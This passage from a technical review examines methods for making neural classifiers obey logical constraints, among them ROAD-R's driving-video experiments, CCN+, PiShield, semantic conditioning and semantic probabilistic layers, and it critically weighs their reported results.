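Empty predictions cause more trouble, because minimal-distance correction turns every empty box into a traffic light. The constraints don't require a traffic light to have a colour or a location, so adding the single label "traffic light" makes an empty box admissible. Adding a pedestrian takes three changes, because a pedestrian also needs an action and a location. Suppose a box contains a pedestrian, and the detector gives 0.45 to "pedestrian", 0.40 to "moving away", 0.35 to "right pavement" and 0.02 to "traffic light". The correction still adds a traffic light and raises its score to 0.501, which places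 it above many real traffic lights in the ranking used to compute f-mAP.

The combined method doesn't always avoid this. If average precision is 0.3 for all four labels, the penalty for the traffic light is 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294, and the total penalty for the three correct labels is 0.54. The method finds the pedestrian only if average precision for traffic lights is nearly twice that for the other labels.

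### The results

The table shows the results for RCGRU, the detector that did best overall, and the average rank of each variant across all six detectors. Rank 1 is the best of the ten variants and rank 10 is the worst.

| Variant | RCGRU f-mAP, IoU 0.5 | RCGRU f-mAP, IoU 0.75 | Average rank, IoU 0.5 | Average rank, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 30.78 | 15.98 | 7.08 | 6.67 |
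| Product loss | 30.67 | 16.57 | 5.75 | 3.83 |
| Gödel loss | 29.57 | 15.39 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 31.78 | 17.26 | 4.25 | 5.67 |
| Minimal distance | 30.56 | 15.97 | 9.50 | 7.83 |
| Average precision | 30.78 | 16.02 | 5.75 | 5.00 |
| Average precision × confidence | 30.78 | 16.03 | 5.42 | 4.83 |
| Product loss + combined correction | 30.79 | 16.63 | 4.42 | **3.17** |
| Gödel loss + combined correction | 29.83 | 15.63 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
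| Łukasiewicz loss + combined correction | **31.81** | **17.27** | **2.83** | 4.50 |

Training with the Łukasiewicz penalty raises RCGRU's accuracy at IoU 0.5 by 1.00 point, and correcting the outputs as well adds only another 0.03. Compliance comes entirely from the correction, because RCGRU without constraints broke at least one of them on 92% or more of its predictions.

The other five detectors show how much the benefit varies. Each cell gives f-mAP at IoU 0.5 and then at IoU 0.75:

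| Detector | No constraints | Łukasiewicz loss | Combined correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 / 12.66 | 27.57 / 12.30 | 27.69 / 12.72 | 27.86 / 12.55 |
| I3D | 30.12 / 16.29 | 31.03 / 16.32 | 30.15 / 16.31 | 31.21 / 16.42 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 / 16.64 | 31.63 / 16.34 | 30.51 / 16.66 | 31.65 / 16.39 |
| RCN | 29.64 / 15.82 | 31.02 / 17.25 | 29.82 / 15.89 | 31.02 / 17.26 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 / 14.40 | 28.47 / 13.80 | 28.86 / 14.47 | 28.56 / 13.84 |

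Adding a penalty raised f-mAP over the unconstrained detector in 22 of 36 comparisons, which covered three penalties, six detectors and two IoU levels. The Łukasiewicz penalty raised RCN's f-mAP by 1.4 points at both levels but lowered SlowFast's at both. SlowFast did best with the Gödel penalty, but that penalty lowered RCGRU's f-mAP by more than a point at IoU 0.5. Anyone using this method on a new detector would have to try all three penalties.

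The minimal-distance correction lowered f-mAP in all 12 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.40 points. The two weighted corrections never lowered it, but they raised it by at most 0.18 points.

### Why the penalty didn't reduce violations

Giunchiglia and colleagues found that none of the penalties significantly reduced violations when used in training. For RCLSTM, the model they plot as an example, at least 90% of predictions were still inadmissible with every penalty. This is surprising because the penalties reward only satisfying the constraints.

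The way fuzzy logic handles the two constraints that an empty box breaks may partly explain this. The Łukasiewicz version of "at least one agent" adds up the ten agent scores and is fully satisfied once the sum reaches 1. Ten scores of 0.1 therefore bring the penalty for that constraint to zero, although each is far below a threshold of 0.5.

The anchor boxes probably matter too. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian and colleagues describe the penalty as an average over all anchor boxes, about 67,000 per training step in their memory test. Most of these boxes cover empty road, buildings or sky and should get no labels. The task loss pushes every score in them towards 0, while the penalty pushes up at least one agent score and one location score. The constraints requiring an agent and a location hold for every annotated box, but nobody checked them against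 the background, where they are false. If this is right, dropping those two constraints for background boxes might make the penalty more effective, though the experiments don't test that.

### How far to trust the gains

The largest improvements are about one point on a score of about 30. The tables give a single score for each variant, with no repeated runs or standard deviations, so they don't show how much a detector's score would vary across random seeds.

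Giunchiglia and colleagues also report each method at its best setting. They tried three values of α for the penalties and nine thresholds for the corrections, and the chosen settings often differ between the two IoU levels. This suggests that they picked the settings using the same scores they report. The highest of nine scores will tend to look like an improvement even if the method does nothing, so the finding that weighted correction never lowers accuracy is weaker than it sounds. The evidence against minimal distance is more convincing, because it did worse every time even at its best threshold.

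Choice of settings matters less for the Łukasiewicz penalty, where α = 10 was best for every detector at both levels.

The difference in average rank at IoU 0.5 (2.83 against 7.08) is not significant at the 5% level by the Bonferroni–Dunn test, a standard test for such ranks. With ten methods and only six detectors, the test requires a gap of about 4.85 from the baseline, and the gap here is 4.25. The test is cautious, so the gain may still be real. But the six detectors share most of their architecture and all of their data, so they provide less evidence than six independent trials would.

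The small number of videos is another limit. *ROAD* (2021) reports that participants in an earlier competition on the same recordings had 18 videos for training and validation, which leaves four for testing. Thousands of boxes from a few drives through one city contain much less information than thousands of independent examples would.

In a separate follow-up for his master's thesis at UCLouvain, Packo tried to save computation by applying the penalty only in a short extra round of training, after the detector had already been trained. This brought no significant improvement. He also designed new corrections based on the model's confidence in its predictions, and these consistently did better than the ones in ROAD-R. So correction can probably achieve more than the small gains in the original experiment.

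### Training with fewer labelled frames

A penalty for broken constraints should help most when annotations are scarce. Stoian and colleagues tested this on ROAD-R, but first they had to solve a memory problem. The obvious way to compute the penalty uses a three-dimensional table with an entry for every combination of anchor box, constraint and label. With 55,000 anchor boxes in each of ten frames, 200 constraints and 50 labels, one table takes about 20 GiB. The calculation needs five tables, and the largest graphics card of the time could not hold the resulting 100 GiB.

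Almost all of that table is empty, because most constraints involve only two labels. Stoian and colleagues therefore keep a much smaller table with one entry for each anchor box and constraint. They go through the labels one at a time and update only the constraints that include that label. On a 24 GiB card, the obvious method could handle at most 40 constraints, and theirs handled all 243.

They then trained RCGRU on different shares of the annotated data. The table gives f-mAP at IoU 0.5, with the change from the unconstrained detector in brackets:

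| Share of labels used | No constraints | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 (+1.85) | 26.24 (+1.75) | 24.53 (+0.04) |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 (+3.95) | 29.13 (+2.32) | 26.96 (+0.15) |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 (+1.15) | 34.07 (+2.51) | 31.66 (+0.10) |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 (+0.82) | 33.89 (+0.32) | 34.06 (+0.49) |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 (−1.23) | 34.42 (+1.03) | 33.34 (−0.05) |

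The largest gains come with few labels. With 20% of the annotations, the Gödel penalty brought the detector close to the performance it reached with 50% and no constraints. But the gains are larger at 20% than at 10%, and the unconstrained detector did slightly worse with all the labels than with three-quarters of them, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The test set isn't public, so these scores come from the validation videos, at whichever point in training gave the best result. This raises the scores in every column, so it explains why they are higher than in the original experiment better than it explains the differences between columns.

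With all the labels, the changes are nearly the same as in the first ROAD-R experiment. There, the Łukasiewicz penalty raised the score by 1.00 points, while the Gödel penalty lowered it by 1.21 and the product penalty lowered it by 0.11. Unless the two papers share trained networks, this similarity is some evidence that the one-point gain for RCGRU is not just chance.

Stoian and colleagues also added unlabelled frames, on which the penalty is the only training signal. They used 10% of the data with labels and another 10% without. At first this made little difference with the Gödel penalty, and it lowered the score with the Łukasiewicz penalty from 26.24 to 25.48. They suspected that the penalty was interfering with early training, when the network can't yet recognise anything. So they first trained on labelled frames alone, then switched on the penalty and added the unlabelled frames. The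 score rose with all three penalties, and the product penalty, which had been nearly useless, reached 27.24, 2.75 points above the unconstrained detector.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the unlabelled frames. Stoian and colleagues don't report a run that used the delayed penalty with only labelled frames, and the delay might have helped by itself.

The poster reports larger gains from a different method, in which the network labels unannotated frames itself and the constraints help clean up those labels. With 10% of the annotations, f-mAP rose from 15.12 to 21.98. But Stoian and colleagues reached 24.49 using RCGRU with the same share of labels and no constraints. They trained it for 110 passes through the data, compared with 30 when it had all the labels. Differences in evaluation explain some of the gap between 15.12 and 24.49, but the two studies' scores differ by less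 than 3 points when all the labels are used. The poster's baseline was probably weak because it had not trained for long enough. Giunchiglia and colleagues call the poster's results preliminary.

### Constraints written by a language model

People wrote the 243 constraints by hand. Giunchiglia and colleagues call the effort negligible compared with annotating 22 videos, but in the 2022 preprint they note that deciding what to require involves everyone with a stake in the system. When Bortolotti and colleagues had language models write constraints instead, ROAD-R was one of the hardest of their 18 tasks. Only gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the three models they tested at this stage, produced a usable set. The set from qwen3-8b was degenerate, and the training run with olmo3-32b-think's set failed.

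The constraint set from gpt-oss-120b allowed 3% more predictions than the human one, but it wrongly ruled out some predictions as well as wrongly permitting others. Bortolotti and colleagues put each set into a layer that enforces it by construction. The network's F1 was 0.31 with the human constraints and 0.09 lower with the generated ones.

The wrong constraints may not explain all of that drop. On one of the other tasks, a set logically equivalent to the human one also gave an F1 0.09 lower, so differences of this size can arise between training runs. But a layer that enforces a wrong constraint makes some correct answers impossible, however good the network is. Someone could find mistakes in the human list, such as the one about red and amber, by reading its 243 short lines. A generated list needs the same reading, by someone who knows both British traffic lights and what the annotators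 meant by "brake".

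## CCN+ and PiShield: an output layer that enforces the rules

On ROAD-R, the penalty improved some detectors, but their outputs still broke the rules. The MaxSAT solver made the outputs follow the rules but didn't change what the detectors had learned. Giunchiglia's slides *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints* describe a network corrected this way as "unaware" of the correction. A constraint layer is an attempt to enforce the rules while also letting the network learn from them. It corrects the scores using only maximums, minimums and subtraction from 1, so gradients can pass through it during training.

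### Hierarchies: the parent takes the highest score

In the simplest constraints, one label is a special case of another. A medical image that shows the stomach, for example, also shows the gastrointestinal system. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduces a layer for such hierarchies. The layer gives each parent label the highest score among the parent and all its subclasses. If the network scores "stomach" at 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" at 0.1, the layer returns 0.3 for both. A parent therefore never scores lower than its subclasses, so no threshold produces a violation, whatever the network's weights.

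A maximum passes the gradient only to its largest input, because a small change to any other input leaves the result the same. This can mislead training. Suppose the image shows the intestine, so "gastrointestinal system" is right and "stomach" is wrong. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, charges −ln(score) for a label that is present and −ln(1 − score) for one that is absent. On the layer's outputs, that comes to

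−ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3)

Both terms depend on the stomach score. The first has a slope of 1.4, which pushes the score down, and the second has a slope of −3.3, which pushes it up. The total is −1.9, so training raises the score for a stomach that isn't in the picture. The parent's own score of 0.1 gets no gradient.

Deep hierarchies make this worse. If a wrong label has ten correct parents that all score lower than it does, the ordinary loss raises the wrong label's score until it reaches 0.91.

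Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore adapt the loss. When a parent is present, the adapted loss counts a subclass's score towards the parent's score only if the subclass is present too. In the example, the second term becomes −ln(0.1), which has a slope of −10 with respect to the parent's score, and only the first term affects the stomach score. Training now raises the parent's score and lowers the stomach score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the adapted loss never pushes a score in the wrong direction.

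If the image does show a stomach, the network can use the subclass's score for the parent class. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz demonstrated this with a tiny network that classified points in a square. The subclass was one rectangle, and the parent was that rectangle together with a second, larger one. When the two rectangles were apart, the network used the subclass's score for the parent at every point in the subclass. It did so at 85% of those points when the rectangles partly overlapped, and at none of them when the smaller rectangle lay inside the larger.

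In another test, with nine rectangles, they kept the layer and changed only the loss. Over ten runs, the average area under the precision–recall curve (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.938 with the ordinary loss to 0.974 with the adapted one, and the lowest score rose from 0.871 to 0.964.

### Rules that contain "not"

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) extended the layer to rules such as "if an image shows the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower abdomen". Such a rule can require labels to be present or absent, but it can only conclude that a label is present. The new layer, CCN, takes the lowest score among the conditions, using 1 − score for a label that must be absent. If the conclusion's score is lower, CCN raises it to that value.

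One of their numerical examples can be applied to a simplified abdomen with only two parts. The network scores "abdomen" at 0.6, "upper" at 0.2 and "lower" at 0.3. Either part implies the abdomen, and an abdomen without the upper part implies the lower part. In this last rule, "abdomen" scores 0.6 and "not upper" scores 0.8, so the layer raises "lower" to 0.6, the smaller of the two, and the prediction then satisfies the rules.

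Suppose the image shows the upper abdomen. The output for "lower" is a copy of the abdomen score, so training with the ordinary loss reduces the wrong "lower" score by reducing "abdomen", even though "abdomen" is correct. The adapted loss replaces the score of every true condition with 1. Only the false condition, "not upper", can then change, so training corrects the error by raising "upper".

The direction in which a rule is written also affects which label the layer adds. "Abdomen and not upper implies lower" is logically equivalent to "abdomen and not lower implies upper", but with the second version, the layer would have raised "upper" to 0.6 and labelled this image correctly. Semantic loss, by contrast, is always the same for logically equivalent sets of constraints.

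The layer also needs a label's final score before it can apply "not" to that label, so it sorts the labels into groups, called strata, and processes the groups in order. The labels can't be sorted this way for a pair of rules like "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A". If both scores are low, applying the two rules at once adds both labels, although one would be enough. When the labels can be sorted, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the layer satisfies all the rules and adds only labels that a rule requires.

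CCN can add labels but can't remove any, so it can't correct a prediction that a traffic light is both red and green. Of the 243 constraints in ROAD-R, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together.

### CCN+ and the traffic light

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction. It accepts any constraint built from labels with "and", "or" and "not", applies several inference rules in the output layer, and adapts the cross-entropy loss to that layer.

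Such a layer can work by directly extending the 2021 formulas, though CCN+'s own rules may differ in detail. The layer sets the labels one at a time. The labels already set put a minimum on the next label's score if they require that label to be present, and a maximum if they require it to be absent.

In the traffic-light example, the scores are 0.9 for traffic light, 0.6 for red, 0.1 for yellow and 0.55 for green. If the layer fixes them in that order, traffic light and red keep their scores. A red traffic light can't also be yellow or green. The lower of the scores for traffic light and red is 0.6, so yellow and green can each be at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Yellow is already below that. A traffic light that is neither red nor yellow must be green, and the lowest score among these conditions is 0.4, for "not red", so green must also be at least 0.4. The layer therefore lowers green from 0.55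 to 0.4, and the prediction is a red light.

Other orders give other answers:

| Order | Traffic light | Red | Yellow | Green | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, red, yellow, green | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Red light |
| Traffic light, green, yellow, red | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Green light |
| Red, yellow, green, traffic light | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Red and green, no traffic light |

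All three predictions are admissible, including the absurd last one, which only a further constraint would exclude.

In the first order, the layer returns 0.4 for green whether the network's own score for green is 0.01 or 0.99, because the other three labels already determine the answer. A light with 0.51 for red and 0.99 for green would come out red. The best ROAD-R correction weighed the two scores against each other, but this layer gives priority to whichever colour comes first.

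Fixing labels one by one can also leave a later label with no permitted value. Suppose an engineer adds the rule that only a traffic light can show a colour, and the layer still fixes the colours first, keeping both red and green. The new rule then requires a traffic light, while the old constraint against red and green forbids one. To avoid this, the software must work out beforehand that the two rules together always exclude "red and green", and apply that consequence when it fixes green. In the worst case, the number of such consequences grows very quickly with the number of constraints.

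The ordinary loss causes the same problem here. Suppose the network scores a yellow light at 0.9 for traffic light, 0.3 for red and 0.1 for yellow. In the first order, the layer returns 0.7 for green, which is 1 minus the red score. To reduce this false green, the ordinary loss raises the red score, with the same total slope of −1.9 as in the stomach example. The remedy from 2021 also works here. Since "traffic light" and "not red" are true, the loss should correct only the false condition, "not yellow".

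### PiShield's results

PiShield, which can apply such a layer in training or only at inference, also has one for linear inequalities. This second layer can, for example, stop a program that generates artificial patient records from giving a patient a maximum haemoglobin level below the minimum. Stoian and colleagues report three results with PiShield's layers in training:

| Task | Measure | Baseline | With PiShield |
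|---|---|---|---|
| Driving video (ROAD-R) | f-mAP | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Gene functions, 8 datasets | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| Artificial data tables, 5 datasets | F1 | 0.430 | 0.458 |

Stoian and colleagues call the baselines unconstrained. If that means the baselines lack the layer, the table shows what adding it achieves, but not whether it has to be there during training. Attaching the same layer to a network that has already been trained would give the same guarantee and perhaps some of the accuracy gain.

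The driving baseline also looks low. In the first ROAD-R experiment, the six unconstrained detectors averaged 0.296 at IoU 0.5, and 0.304 with the Łukasiewicz penalty and the combined correction. The runs behind PiShield's figures may have used different settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are little evidence that the layer beats the older combination of a penalty and a solver.

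### Trained in or attached afterwards?

The gene-function baseline turns out not to be unconstrained. Stoian and colleagues took this row from the 2020 study, which compared three versions of a network on eight sets of yeast genes, most of them with 499 possible functions. The averages over the eight sets are:

| Version | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Correction after training: lower the subclass to the parent's score | Ordinary | 0.225 |
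| Layer in training: raise the parent to the subclass's score | Ordinary | 0.237 |
| Layer in training: raise the parent to the subclass's score | Adapted | 0.241 |

PiShield's 0.225 is the average for the first version, whose predictions already satisfied every constraint. This row of its table therefore compares training-time integration with post-hoc correction.

However, the first two versions differ in two ways. One corrects after training by lowering the subclass, while the other corrects during training by raising the parent. Three-quarters of the total gain (0.012 of 0.016) lies between these two versions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two differences. Separating them would take a fourth version, with the maximum layer attached to a network trained without it. The remaining 0.004 comes from the adapted loss alone. This gain is small, but the adapted loss did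 better on all eight sets.

These scores may favour Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's method, because they come from the same validation data the two used to choose their network's size and learning rate. Their method also took longer to train, averaging about 75 passes through the data compared with 58 for the corrected network. On separate test data, it was the best of five methods on 17 of 20 datasets, but the other four were different systems, so this result is only weak evidence about when to apply the constraints.

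The 2021 paper does compare using the same formulas during training with applying them afterwards. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz trained one small network with the CCN layer and the adapted loss. They trained another without either, then corrected its outputs using the layer's formulas. The task again involved points in two rectangles, with three labels linked by rules. Maps of the predictions show that the first network learned all three regions easily. The second had trouble learning two of them, and the correction could make its predictions worse because the rules spread a mistake in one label to others.

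The networks in this test had only four hidden neurons. A network that small gains a lot if the rules can supply a difficult label, while a large one might learn all three labels anyway. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also report that, on 16 real datasets, CCN outperformed four established classifiers whose outputs had been corrected to satisfy the constraints. This comparison is closer to practice, but the classifiers differed from CCN in other ways besides the timing of the correction. Giunchiglia and colleagues evaluated CCN+ on 19 datasets, including the driving data, and report that it outperformed both its purely neural counterparts and the best existing methods.

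The traffic-light example suggests why training with the layer could help. In the first order, the layer ignores the green score whenever the traffic-light score is high. A network trained with the layer gets feedback on the corrected output, so it learns to keep the red score low on images of green lights. A network trained without it may recognise green lights mainly through a high green score, which the layer then discards. If this is the main reason training with the layer helps, a correction that weighs all the scores would lose less performance when added only after training.

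### What the layer guarantees

The layer guarantees only that outputs satisfy the listed constraints, and a false constraint causes errors during training as well as afterwards. If the layer includes a rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and amber, its output for a British red-and-amber light can never match a correct annotation, because at least one of "traffic light", "red" and "amber" has to stay at or below 0.5.

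ROAD-R's rule that every box has an agent is false for background boxes, and it could do more harm here than with the MaxSAT correction. Suppose a box shows empty road and the network correctly gives all ten agents a score of 0.02. Under the formulas above, the layer would raise the last agent in the order to 0.98, rather than just past the threshold, and the car would detect, say, a bus that isn't there. An engineer would have to apply the layer only to boxes that contain something, and would need another way to identify those boxes.

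Giunchiglia's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints* (2022), presents compliance by design as an alternative to testing, which can't rule out faults, and to formal verification, which becomes too slow for large networks. But the layer checks only the labels, so it would accept "green light" for a photo of a red light, or "cyclist" for a pedestrian. Giunchiglia's slides list constraints linking a network's inputs to its outputs among the open questions.

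## Using the rules only at inference: semantic conditioning

Semantic conditioning considers all the scores together, whereas the layer in the CCN+ example sets the labels in a fixed order and can ignore the score of a colour that comes late. It treats the scores as probabilities, as semantic loss does, and returns the most probable admissible prediction. Engineers can build it into training or add it to a trained network. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* compares the two options and makes the strongest case for using the rules only at inference.

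### Conditioning on the constraints

As in semantic loss, let P(y) be the probability of drawing a complete prediction y, and let P(K) be the total probability of all admissible predictions. Conditioning on the constraints sets the probability of every inadmissible prediction to 0 and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

P(y | K) = P(y) / P(K)

In the traffic-light example, the scores are 0.9 for traffic light, 0.6 for red, 0.1 for yellow and 0.55 for green, and P(K) is 0.513:

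| Prediction | Before conditioning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, red and green | 0.267 | 0 |
| Traffic light and red | 0.219 | 0.426 |
| Traffic light and green | 0.178 | 0.347 |
| Traffic light and yellow | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| No traffic light (eight predictions together) | 0.100 | 0.195 |

The network's first choice was the contradictory one. After conditioning, the most probable prediction is a red light, with a probability of 0.426.

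*Improving Neural-based Classification* compares four ways of combining a training loss with a rule for choosing the prediction. In the losses, y is the correct answer:

| Technique | Training loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | −ln P(y) | Most probable |
| Penalty in training (semantic loss) | −ln P(y) − λ ln P(K) | Most probable |
| Semantic conditioning | −ln P(y \| K) | Most probable admissible |
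| Semantic conditioning at inference | −ln P(y) | Most probable admissible |

The two techniques that use the constraints in the loss have opposite effects on P(K), the probability the network gives to admissible predictions. Because P(y | K) is P(y) divided by P(K), the loss for semantic conditioning equals −ln P(y) + ln P(K), which is the penalty formula with λ = −1. The penalty rewards the network for making admissible predictions probable. With conditioning, the division by P(K) makes this unnecessary, and the network only has to rank the correct answer above the other admissible ones. A network trained this way therefore has to keep its conditioning step at inference, and its raw scores may break the constraints more often than those of an ordinary network.

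Most image classifiers already use a form of semantic conditioning. If the only constraint is that exactly one class applies, semantic conditioning is the same as softmax, the standard final step of a network that picks one class. Softmax depends only on how the scores compare with one another, so the network could score every class above 0.99 individually and still classify well.

Conditioning only at inference also makes the constraints easy to change. An engineer who discovers that British traffic lights show red and amber together can delete the constraint that forbids this without changing the weights. If semantic conditioning was used in training, the weights have adapted to the old constraints and may need retraining.

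### A guarantee about accuracy

If the weights stay the same and the true labels satisfy the constraints, conditioning at inference provably never lowers exact-match accuracy, the share of images on which every label is right.

If the network gets every label right on an image without correction, the true answer is already its most probable prediction. Conditioning eliminates the inadmissible predictions and divides the probabilities of the rest, including the true answer, by the same number. The order of the remaining predictions doesn't change, so the true answer is still the most probable and every label is still right. Accuracy rises whenever the most probable prediction was inadmissible and the true answer is the most probable of the admissible ones.

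The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the probabilities are, but it is weaker than it seems, because it holds for any correction that leaves admissible predictions unchanged. ROAD-R's minimal-distance correction is one example, yet it lowered f-mAP in all 12 comparisons.

The two facts are compatible because exact match can't get worse on a prediction that is already wrong, whereas f-mAP evaluates each label separately. Minimal-distance correction ignores the network's scores, so it often removes a correct label or adds a wrong one.

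Semantic conditioning at inference finds the most probable admissible prediction, which is the same as solving ROAD-R's MaxSAT problem with a different penalty for each change. The penalty for changing a label with score s is |ln(s / (1 − s))|, which is zero at 0.5 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0 or 1. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 for dropping green, 0.41 for dropping red and 2.20 for dropping the traffic light.

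These penalties also correct the missed pedestrian in the ROAD-R example, where minimal distance added a traffic light instead. The pedestrian's three labels scored 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, so adding them has a total penalty of 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.62 = 1.23. The traffic light scored 0.02, and adding it has a penalty of 3.89, so conditioning adds the pedestrian's labels.

That should do less harm to f-mAP, but this isn't guaranteed, because conditioning still removes the correct label if the light in the example is really green. *Improving Neural-based Classification* lists ROAD-R among the datasets for future work, so its experiments don't show whether f-mAP suffers less there.

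### Experiments across network sizes

Most studies in this field test a method on two or three networks. *Improving Neural-based Classification* instead trained the same design at several sizes, to find out whether the benefit of constraints disappears as networks grow. It compared the four techniques on three image datasets:

- MNIST, the handwritten digits, where each image shows exactly one of ten digits.
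- CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs. It has 20 broad classes, such as reptiles, and each contains five narrow ones, such as crocodiles and lizards. The constraints say that a narrow class implies its broad class and that classes on the same level exclude each other.
- A part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The experiment used 100 classes and their parent classes, 271 labels in all, with similar constraints.

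Each network was trained for up to 100 passes through the data, and every run was repeated with several random seeds. Performance was measured by exact-match accuracy.

On all three datasets and across network sizes, both forms of conditioning clearly beat the unconstrained network and the network trained with a penalty. The advantage shrank as the networks grew, but it levelled off above zero. The main text shows the gains only in graphs, without exact figures. An earlier paper on the method, *Semantic Conditioning at Inference*, likewise reports higher accuracy in the limit, as well as better use of data and parameters.

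Networks learned faster when they were conditioned during training as well as at inference. Their lead over networks conditioned only at inference was largest in the first few training passes and much smaller by the end, and it was smaller for larger networks. This suggests that retraining a large, fully trained model with the constraints would add little to what conditioning at inference already provides.

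The baseline makes the gains look larger than they would be in practice, though. The unconstrained network predicts yes or no for each digit independently, so it can output both 3 and 8, or no digit. Digit classifiers are rarely built this way. On MNIST, conditioning at inference picks the digit with the highest score, and conditioning in training gives an ordinary softmax classifier. The CIFAR-100 constraints are almost as restrictive, allowing at most 121 predictions (nothing, a broad class alone, or a narrow class with its broad class) out of about 10³⁶.

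The 243 driving constraints of ROAD-R are much less restrictive. They allow almost five million predictions, so they narrow down the right answer less, and using them to correct a network's outputs probably helps less.

The comparison also put the penalty at a disadvantage because all the images had labels, and a penalty helps most when labels are scarce, as the semantic-loss and ROAD-R experiments showed. None of the four techniques combined a penalty in training with a correction at inference, the combination that worked best on ROAD-R. The larger networks came from the DenseNet family, a 2017 design, so extending the trend to today's much larger models is a guess.

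### Dropping the independence assumption

All four techniques treat the labels as independent before they apply the constraints. Suppose a distant figure could be either a pedestrian on the pavement or a cyclist in the road, and the network gives each of the four labels a score of 0.5. The constraints require one agent and one location, but they allow pedestrians in the road and cyclists on the pavement. After conditioning, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25, although the image supports only two of them.

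Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the independent scores with a joint distribution over all the labels. The layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and q is the joint distribution, whose parameters come from the network. The factor c is 1 if the prediction satisfies the constraints and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(x) rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. If q treats the labels as independent, this is semantic conditioning. One simple alternative is a weighted mixture of several such distributions. In the example, one component could describe a pedestrian on the pavement and the other a cyclist in the road, each with a weight of 0.5.

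Both q and c are circuits like those used for semantic loss. If their structures match, computing the formula takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. In a second version, a single circuit encodes the constraints and the network sets the weights on the circuit's "or" gates. In both versions, the layer trains with the rest of the network by minimising −ln p(y | x) for the correct answer.

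With a mixture, finding the most probable prediction exactly can be too slow, so Ahmed and colleagues use a fast approximation. The result is still admissible, but it may not be the most probable admissible answer, so the accuracy proof no longer applies.

They first repeated the grid-path and sushi experiments from the original semantic-loss study. They then added a harder task, in which a network sees a map from the video game *Warcraft II* and has to find the cheapest route across a 12 × 12 grid:

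| Task | Measure | Plain network | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Valid path | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Grid path | Entire answer right | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Grid path | Individual labels right | 85.9% | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| Sushi ranking | Valid ranking | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| Sushi ranking | Entire answer right | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Sushi ranking | Individual labels right | 75.8% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
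| Warcraft route | Valid route | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| Warcraft route | Entire answer right | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |
| Warcraft route | Individual labels right | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96.3% |

On the Warcraft maps, the layer got many more routes entirely right but slightly fewer individual labels. Ahmed and colleagues explain that scoring labels one by one favours models that treat them as independent. For example, suppose a traffic light is red with probability 0.4, yellow with 0.3 and green with 0.3. Predicting no colour always gets one label wrong. Predicting red gets none wrong 40% of the time and two wrong 60% of the time, or 1.2 on average. Counting individual labels therefore gives the inadmissible answer a better score, even though it is never entirely right.

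The same pattern appears in a comparison with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer for hierarchies. The semantic probabilistic layer got significantly more answers entirely right on 11 of 12 datasets and about as many on the other. On images of microscopic algae, for instance, the share of entirely correct answers rose from 48.2% to 58.7%. The share of correct individual labels was slightly lower on 11 of the 12 datasets.

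It isn't clear how much of this improvement requires training with the layer. The plain network drew a valid route on 56.9% of the Warcraft maps and the correct route on 55.0%, so nearly all of the layer's 23-point gain must come from maps where the plain network's route was invalid. Those are also the maps where a correction at inference would change the answer. Ahmed and colleagues didn't try conditioning the plain network at inference, so the gain could come from the correction, from the joint distribution or from training with both.

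### Ontologies compiled to circuits

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they can be related. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) gives an example from music, in which artists and record labels are different kinds of things and only an artist can influence an artist. A program that reads biographies should therefore never conclude that the label Dischord Records influenced The Smiths.

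Their method turns an ontology into logical constraints and compiles these into a circuit. To test it, they generated an artificial ontology with ten mutually exclusive kinds of things and five relations. They sampled 100 individuals from the circuit and turned the facts about them into noisy vectors. A network received the vectors for two individuals and their relations, and had to recover each individual's kind and every relation between the two. They trained it on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500.

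The table compares a plain network with three neuro-symbolic ones on four datasets, which differ in the shape of the noise. DeepProbLog is a logic programming language that can take a network's outputs as probabilities. Each cell gives consistency and then exact match, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Plain network | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss (λ = 0.01) | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
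| A | 0.291 / 0.134 | 1.000 / 0.030 | 0.993 / 0.132 | 1.000 / 0.219 |
| B | 0.307 / 0.306 | 0.998 / 0.051 | 0.985 / 0.306 | 1.000 / 0.500 |
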